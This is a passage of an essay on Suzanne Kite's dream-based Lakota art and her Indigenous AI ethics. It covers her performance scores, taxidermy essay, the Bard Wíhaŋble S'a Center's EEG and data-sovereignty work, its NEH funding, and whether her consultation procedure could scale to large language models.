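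*Wičháȟpi Wóihanbleya (Dreamlike Star)* (2024) combines the dreams and the braid. Kite began by translating three months of her own dreams with the shape kit. Each week, she sent the designs to an embroidery machine in a New York gallery, and it stitched them onto a long roll of black fabric. This was a separate work, *Oíhaŋke Waníča (Infinity)* (2023), and musicians including her aunt, the violinist Alicia Svigals, played from it. Kite then rearranged the symbols into one compact score. In the installation, visitors see the score as found stones on a mirrored floor, an animated projection and a print on the wall. They hear one of her poems with an orchestral version of the score.

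For the solo performance, Kite and the Muscogee choreographer Olivia Camfield gave each symbol a movement. Kite stands among the stones and moves through the score symbol by symbol, with sensors on her body and on a long braid. Software by Sean Hellfritsch uses the sensor data to raise or lower the pitch of the audio, distort or delay the sound, and change the video. When she reaches the centre, she repeats her movements in reverse. The poem also runs forwards and then backwards. In Surface's *In Suzanne Kite's Practice, the Cosmos Collide*, Kite says this mirroring reflects the Lakota principle of reciprocity.

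Accounts differ on how much of this AI does. Tang calls the stone patterns "AI translations" of Kite's dreams, whereas the MIT curators write that Kite translated the dreams herself with the shape kit. The curators' account is more likely to be right for this work, because they name who did each step. Tang may have had other works in mind. In Creative Capital's *Ohutkan / Wachacha Wiwihanble (Dreaming Roots / Blooms)*, for example, Kite proposes an AI system that would converse with her through dreams, in geometric designs, while she sleeps on a hill in South Dakota. By 2026 she was also describing research in which a computer represents each Lakota symbol as a position in a mathematical space, so that related symbols lie close together. Such software could compare designs, but someone would still have to decide which shapes stood for a dream.

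### Dreams and the dissertation

Dreams were part of Kite's work while she was writing her dissertation, but they probably became central only around the time she finished it. Her August 2020 statement is mostly about the body, listening and performance. A few months later she told Bellow that Lakota women's geometry is meant to turn a dream or vision into a legible story, and *Wógligleya* followed in 2021. In a statement for her 2023 United States Artists fellowship, she says she has focused "this year" on knowledge that comes in dreams or visions. The MIT curators also date her turn to dreams to "recent years".

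The dissertation passages that the curators quote are about songs, stones, listening and protocol. One defines "cosmologyscapes", a term Kite takes from the Tuscarora scholar Jolene Rickard, as the web of relationships among humans and nonhumans in a place, where place includes both land and cosmos. Another describes art as a way to create new knowledge "while pursuing the unknowable". Dreams fit easily into both ideas, but neither passage is about them. "Dreamlike Star" is therefore better evidence of how Kite later used the research than of what she argued in 2023.

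### What others can check

Nobody can compare the stones in "Dreamlike Star" with the dreams behind them, because even a record written on waking would be only Kite's report. Kite also intends the designs to have several possible readings. She writes that musicians, dreams and audience create the meaning together, and that the method preserves "sovereignty in interpretation". This makes the designs flexible scores but weak evidence about the dreams, because hardly any reading could be wrong.

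There may still be limits on what the shapes can mean. *Iron Road*, one of the videos in the 2021 exhibition, includes the story of Kite's great-great-grandmother Elizabeth Iron Road, who escaped the Wounded Knee Massacre on foot. When Tinworks Art, an arts organisation in Montana, showed the video, Kite laid out the story nearby in stones, and the speakers in the video gave viewers a vocabulary for reading them. A viewer could misread these stones, because the story exists apart from the design. Kite could test the dream designs in a similar way by asking people who know the shape kit to read them without help and checking how far they agree. Agreement would show that the designs carry shared meanings, but not where the dreams came from.

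In spring 2023, Kite and the Cherokee artist Robbie Wing published *Listening to Nonhumans*, written instructions for groups of up to ten people. The group walks in silence, listening to different sounds for five minutes at a time, and then lies down in the dark to dream together for half an hour. Afterwards they discuss which nonhumans they felt invited to listen to, and share a meal. Anyone can repeat the procedure, but it raises the same difficulty, because two groups that heard different things could not settle which had listened better.

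Kite probably does not think everything in the work should be open to checking. Tang reports that she affirms that Indigenous knowledge "is not for all people" and wants her work to be legible to her elders. Witt told her during the fieldwork, "I got to keep secrets." Her grandfather said there are things a person's spirit is not supposed to hear. The MIT curators connect this with what the Stó:lō scholar Dylan Robinson calls "hungry listening", a settler habit of treating Indigenous song as information to capture.

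This is a fair reason to keep a prayer or ceremony private. It also means that Kite's elders and relatives are best placed to judge whether a design is good, and outsiders mostly have to trust their judgment. That is less of a problem for a musical score, which strangers can play without knowing its private meaning, than for a claim that strangers are asked to act on.

### Is the computer a relative or an instrument?

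The Vera List Center describes the 2021 exhibition as an attempt to create a relationship between visitors and "the computer as a nonhuman entity". In a 2020 statement on that year's installation *Itówapi Čík'ala (Little Picture)*, Kite and Ronneberg wrote of engaging with nonhumans through mutual respect and responsibility. This seems to conflict with Kite's remark, reported by Tang in 2025, that AI is an instrument or conduit and not a collaborator. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, though she may also have changed her mind.

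The kinship is with the computer's materials and need not extend to the program. Kite keeps to this in her dissertation, where she writes, "Forming a relationship to AI, we form a relationship to the stones". "Instrument" is a fair description of Wekinator, because it has no aims for the music and the performer decides which surprises to keep.

People can also owe something to an instrument. Witt's ceremonial drum has magnetic stones around its rim, and Kite's diagrams include a required feast for technological tools. She calls Witt a channel and describes her own body in the same way, so she doesn't use "conduit" only for lesser things. But Witt prays and listens before he receives a song, and Kite describes nothing comparable for the software.

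Kite and Wing's claim that human creation "is always a collaboration between humans and nonhumans" leaves a difficulty, because if the computer is a nonhuman entity, it ought to be a collaborator too. Kite could answer that the stones and metals collaborate while the program does not, but she does not quite make that distinction, since she and Ronneberg counted the program's decisions among the materials of *Ínyan Iyé (Telling Rock)*.

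## What her AI ethics took from the research after 2023

In her 2020 chapter, Kite set a standard for other people's computers. She applied much the same standard to one of her own artworks in an essay published in October 2023, the year of her dissertation. Since then she has mainly continued the research at Bard College, where she directs a centre for Indigenous AI. She still holds that makers must answer for their materials and give back more than they take. Her newer work concerns data, including recordings of people's brain activity and accounts of their dreams. Data needs separate treatment because, unlike mining copper, copying a dream record uses nothing up.

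### The taxidermied deer

Kite wrote *Postmodernism Is Not Permission* after another artist used one of her sculptures as an excuse. The sculpture, *Iyátakunipi kte šni (they will come to nothing)*, was a badly preserved baby deer that she bought on eBay for $1,000 and showed in Tulsa, Oklahoma. She thought about adding beadwork but left the animal as it was because she wanted viewers to see the horror of its death and of the cheap scenery around it. She writes that all she could do for the deer was offer tobacco.

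A non-Indigenous artist posted a photo of the sculpture with a poll on whether taxidermy in art could be ethical. The artist then made an installation in Tulsa with three stuffed birds, two of them long-eared owls. Many Indigenous peoples consider owls taboo, or even omens of death.

Kite argues that artists create meaning by making decisions, including the choice of material. An artist who uses an animal's body enters a relationship with that animal, whether or not she thinks about it. The artist owes it recognition as a being, some knowledge of what its body means to the people around her, and something in return. Kite calls refusing to examine this relationship "unethical at best" and adds that ignorance is no more a defense than it is for someone who illegally owns protected birds. She accepts hunting and uses hides herself, but she objects to taxidermy because it freezes an animal in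 place. She compares it to soaking sacred items in formaldehyde so that they can never leave the museum and return to the earth.

Her own deer may not pass this test. She bought it from a seller and only assumes that someone found it starved in the wild. A builder who knew as little about where a circuit board's copper came from would fail the stakeholder stage of her 2020 procedure. Her best defense is that the sculpture was about the wrong done to the deer, but the other artist could have made the same claim about the owls. Kite instead writes that nothing she could say would make the deer's presence ethical. She takes personal responsibility for the other artist's choice, which seems like more than she owes, since she had no part in that installation. She also considers getting her hides from Indigenous hunters in future.

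The change of supplier is easier to check. In March 2026, almost two and a half years after the essay, students at Bard scraped a deer hide donated by Kite's neighbor, a bow hunter. Kite now knew who had killed the deer, but according to Rural Intelligence, a regional news site, she hoped to get the next year's hide from hunters of the Stockbridge-Munsee Community, a Mohican people whose territory once included much of the Hudson Valley.

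The Tulsa show included a video that Kite made by using machine learning to examine text and images about settlers' desire for deer. In her essay, she asks where the deer's body came from, but not where the text and images came from or who might have a claim to them. If not knowing where a hide came from is no defense, the same should apply to training data.

### From steps to questions

Kite returned to her building procedure a month later, in an online talk for the University of Waterloo on 21 November 2023. She kept the sweat lodge as the model for a physical device. As a second example, she described an AI system as several streams of protocol flowing together, or "a confluence of ethics" in the words of the abstract. The idea was not entirely new, since the 2020 chapter already included eight streams.

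The newer element was a set of eleven questions for setting up a protocol stream. In CUNY's online teaching resource *What's the Art in Artificial Intelligence?*, students copy the questions from the recording and answer them for an AI or anything else someone might make. They also list ten considerations for making something in a Good Way. CUNY's page gives the number and purpose of the eleven questions but not their wording.

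The change from steps to questions makes the method easier to use elsewhere. Readers of the 2020 procedure have to work out which steps depend on Lakota relations. Builders in Chile and Ontario can each find their own answer to a question such as whose land a material comes from (an invented example). But a company can answer a question badly and still treat it as done, whereas a person learning to build a lodge has elders who can say that they are not ready.

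### A centre named for dreamers

Bard's Wíhaŋble S'a Center takes its name from the Lakota for "dreamer". According to its website, part of its mission is to write AI guidelines based on Indigenous knowledge and to bring Indigenous scholars together with AI researchers. Its partners are Racing Magpie, a Native-led arts organisation in Rapid City, South Dakota, and Forge Project in New York State, which published the deer essay.

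The centre is also one of six main research nodes, or "pods", in Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led programme to design and build AI from Indigenous knowledge systems. The programme grew out of the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, whose 2019 workshops also led to Kite's chapter. Its founding paper, *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024), argues that AI reproduces bias partly because the Western rationalism behind it excludes many ways of knowing. According to Bard College, the programme joins eight universities with twelve Indigenous community organisations and has grants of $23 million and $2.5 million from the Canadian government. In November 2025, Bard announced that Kite had become codirector of the programme for a four-year term.

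Each pod is supposed to do most of its research with a local community. Jason Edward Lewis, the other codirector named in Bard's announcement, told The Eastern Door in *Making space for Indigenous AI* that it is easy to promise collaboration with a community "and then not actually do it".

People at the Bard pod work with materials by hand. At the March 2026 open house, students and visitors took turns removing hair from a hide with a draw knife. They used the dry-scrape method, which is slower than loosening the hair with an alkaline soak, and Rural Intelligence describes the difficulty as part of the purpose. Scraping a hide for an hour gives a person some idea of the labor a finished one takes. Visitors also tasted maple sap and ate lamb stew together, following Kite's rule that makers should feast and give thanks. It is less clear how these activities change the software.

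The dream research connects more directly to computing. Kite thinks the dream-derived symbols in Lakota women's quillwork and beadwork form an ancient language. The centre's researchers use an electroencephalograph (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, to test whether beading puts people in a state like dreaming. Machine learning helps them interpret the recordings faster. Kite uses "dreaming" broadly to include deep absorption while awake.

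This is a new kind of evidence for her, because other people can examine an EEG recording but not a dream. A convincing test would need to compare beading with sleep and with other absorbing handwork, such as knitting. If knitting produced the same pattern, the result would be about repetitive handwork in general rather than beadwork. Even a pattern unique to beading would not settle Kite's further claim that dreams come "from another realm". Rural Intelligence reports the hypothesis but no results.

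Most of what the centre has shown publicly so far is art. Its largest project is "Cosmologyscape", which Kite leads with the artist Alisha B. Wormsley. Software translates dreams into symbols, and a second tool turns the symbols into sculptural benches. The project also includes nine very large quilts beaded on silk. Bard College (2025) illustrated its announcement with a quilting pattern made from 26 Black and Lakota symbols, so the project already draws on more than the Lakota designs in Kite's earlier scores. Student musicians have also performed at the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, playing scores arranged from Lakota shapes.

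A tool for other people to use is still in progress. In September 2026, Bard College's *Wíhaŋble S’a Center Fall Open House* (2026) listed "Lakȟóta Dream Language" among the centre's initiatives and described it as a "neuro-AI storytelling platform" for exploring dream narratives interactively. The name suggests it will combine the brain recordings with the symbols, but the announcement gives no details of how.

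### Who controls a recorded dream

Consent was simple with the hair-braid interface, because a performer who trained it on her own movements also decided what happened to the data. Consent is harder in the Bard research, because participants give their dreams and brain recordings to a centre that may keep them for years.

Kite's centre plans to borrow from Māori researchers in New Zealand and store data on Indigenous sovereign land. According to Rural Intelligence, elders would define the protocols for its use. This is a form of data sovereignty, the principle that a people should govern data that comes from them. *Relation-Oriented AI* (Brown, Whaanga and Lewis, 2023) includes data sovereignty among seven guidelines from the 2019 workshops. Under that guideline, Indigenous communities decide when to share or protect their data and who holds the rights to it.

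Suppose a student lets the centre record her brain activity while she beads a design from her grandmother. She can consent to the recording, but the design may belong to her family, and an elder might object if the centre gave it to a company to train an image generator. Her signature might be enough under ordinary research consent, but the planned arrangement would also give elders a say. It is harder to decide what should happen if the elders approve but the student changes her mind. A good protocol would probably let her withdraw, since it is her brain activity, but the published plans do not cover this.

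Who can copy from the server also matters more than where it is. Keeping a hard drive on a reservation gives a community physical control and perhaps a stronger legal position, but the community cannot recall a file that someone has already downloaded. In March 2026, the centre described this storage as an aim for the coming year.

### The centre's money

In August 2024, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency, named the centre a humanities research centre on AI and awarded it a $500,000 grant (Bard College, 2024). In April 2025, the agency listed that grant for cancellation, along with those of four other AI centres. The list, a court exhibit in the American Historical Association's *NEH Grants* (2026), shows that the NEH had not yet paid Bard any of the money.

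On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the mass termination of more than 1,400 NEH grants was unlawful, according to a statement from the American Historical Association (2026). She ordered the agency to reinstate them and barred the government from reallocating the money, according to the law firm Feldesman's note *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants Terminated* (2026). The NEH had used AI in the review that led to the terminations. By the end of June it was offering to reinstate grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). There is no public confirmation that Bard has its money back.

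In March 2026, before the ruling, Rural Intelligence still called the centre federally funded and reported that the centre had bought the EEG machine with the NEH grant. This is hard to reconcile with the list, unless Bard paid first and claimed the money later. The centre does not depend on the NEH alone, as it also has $93,000 from the Wagner Foundation for "Cosmologyscape" and belongs to a programme with Canadian support.

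### A model trained on billions of texts

Kite's procedure requires builders to consult the people a device affects. For a language model, those people include everyone who wrote its training data. If a company used one billion texts and one person spent a minute consulting the writer of each, working day and night, this would take about 1,900 years. No version of the procedure that relies on personal relationships can work at this scale.

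The part about stones might scale better. An artist who buys one circuit board has no power over the factory, but a company that orders hundreds of thousands of chips can demand that its suppliers name their mines. It could then pay for consultation at each mine and for repairing the land. This would be expensive, but there are far fewer mines than authors.

A company could deal with communities instead of individuals when it collects data. That makes sense for recordings of an Indigenous language, where the company can ask elders or a tribal government, but much less for a billion web pages by strangers who have no shared institution or representative. The company would have to drop those pages or use them on some other basis, such as licences or the law, which would not create the kind of relationship Kite has in mind.

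Kite mostly responds by working on alternatives. She told Rural Intelligence that she supports Indigenous-led AI research, which often "does not look like ChatGPT or Claude", and that she cares more about developing new systems than about criticising current ones. She had taken a similar position in *Reimagining a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, 2020), where she called the working group's position paper "almost pure solutions". That was too generous, because her own chapter included steps that nobody could yet carry out. Building small alternatives also does little about the large models that companies will train anyway.

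She also thinks critics apply a double standard, faulting Indigenous people for using new technology at all and then for using it less than perfectly. The open house was not pure, since people scraped the hide over a plastic pipe, ate from disposable plates and bought firewood when the campus wood wouldn't light. Her argument is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection only from her, but it doesn't resolve the question of scale, which would be just as hard if a company had written the procedure.

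### Borrowing without appropriating

Brown and colleagues, who took part in the Indigenous Protocol group, write that there is no single Indigenous perspective on AI, and they avoided calling their guidelines a declaration or manifesto. They offer the guidelines as a way to begin a conversation with any company or government that wants to develop AI with Indigenous communities. Mongabay (2026) reported that some Indigenous researchers doubt whether "Indigenous values" exist as a broad category, or whether Indigenous knowledge can be translated into AI tools at all.

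These doubts apply more to a company that wants a general Indigenous checklist than to Kite, who names the relatives she learned from. They also suggest how an outsider could use her work. Under the group's guideline on locality, designers should work in partnership with specific communities. A firm that buys copper from a mine in Arizona should therefore ask the peoples of that area what they expect, rather than import Lakota steps from South Dakota. Kite does something similar at Bard, where she looks to Stockbridge-Munsee hunters for a hide because she is working on another people's homeland.

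The artist who made the owl installation took Kite's use of a dead animal as permission and left out the obligations that came with it. A chip company would make the same mistake if it burned tobacco at a product launch but consulted nobody near its mines. If it consulted the people living there and held no ceremony, it would take much less from the Lakota and come closer to what Kite asks.

Making the method general enough for everyone does weaken it. Kite demands that companies give back more than they take, while Brown and colleagues make "do-no-harm" the core ethic for hardware and its supply chain. Companies will find this weaker duty easier to accept. The group's guidelines do include reciprocity elsewhere.

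### Has anyone adopted it?

No company or public body appears to have adopted Kite's procedure. Brown and colleagues list it among the workshops' "conceptual prototypes", which is a fair description. Its clearest use by others is in teaching, as in the CUNY unit.

Related ideas about data have moved further into practice. IEEE 2890-2025 gives engineers a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, and is listed among the resources for the Indigenous Data Alliance's *It's Never Going To Be A Non-Issue* (2026). BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes tools meant to run inside the communities they serve, including a dental care app that stores health data locally. Kite would presumably approve of both, but neither source connects them to her procedure, and a record of where data came from does not cover the materials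 in the hardware, such as the copper in a server.

Her centre may be the best place for a first trial. Three MBA students there are already trying to calculate the environmental impact of AI and data storage, which Rural Intelligence reports is remarkably difficult. The centre could take one machine it owns, such as the EEG, and try to trace its metals, consult the people near the mines and plan for its disposal. It would probably fail at several stages, but it would learn which failed for lack of money and which failed because a supplier wouldn't answer.
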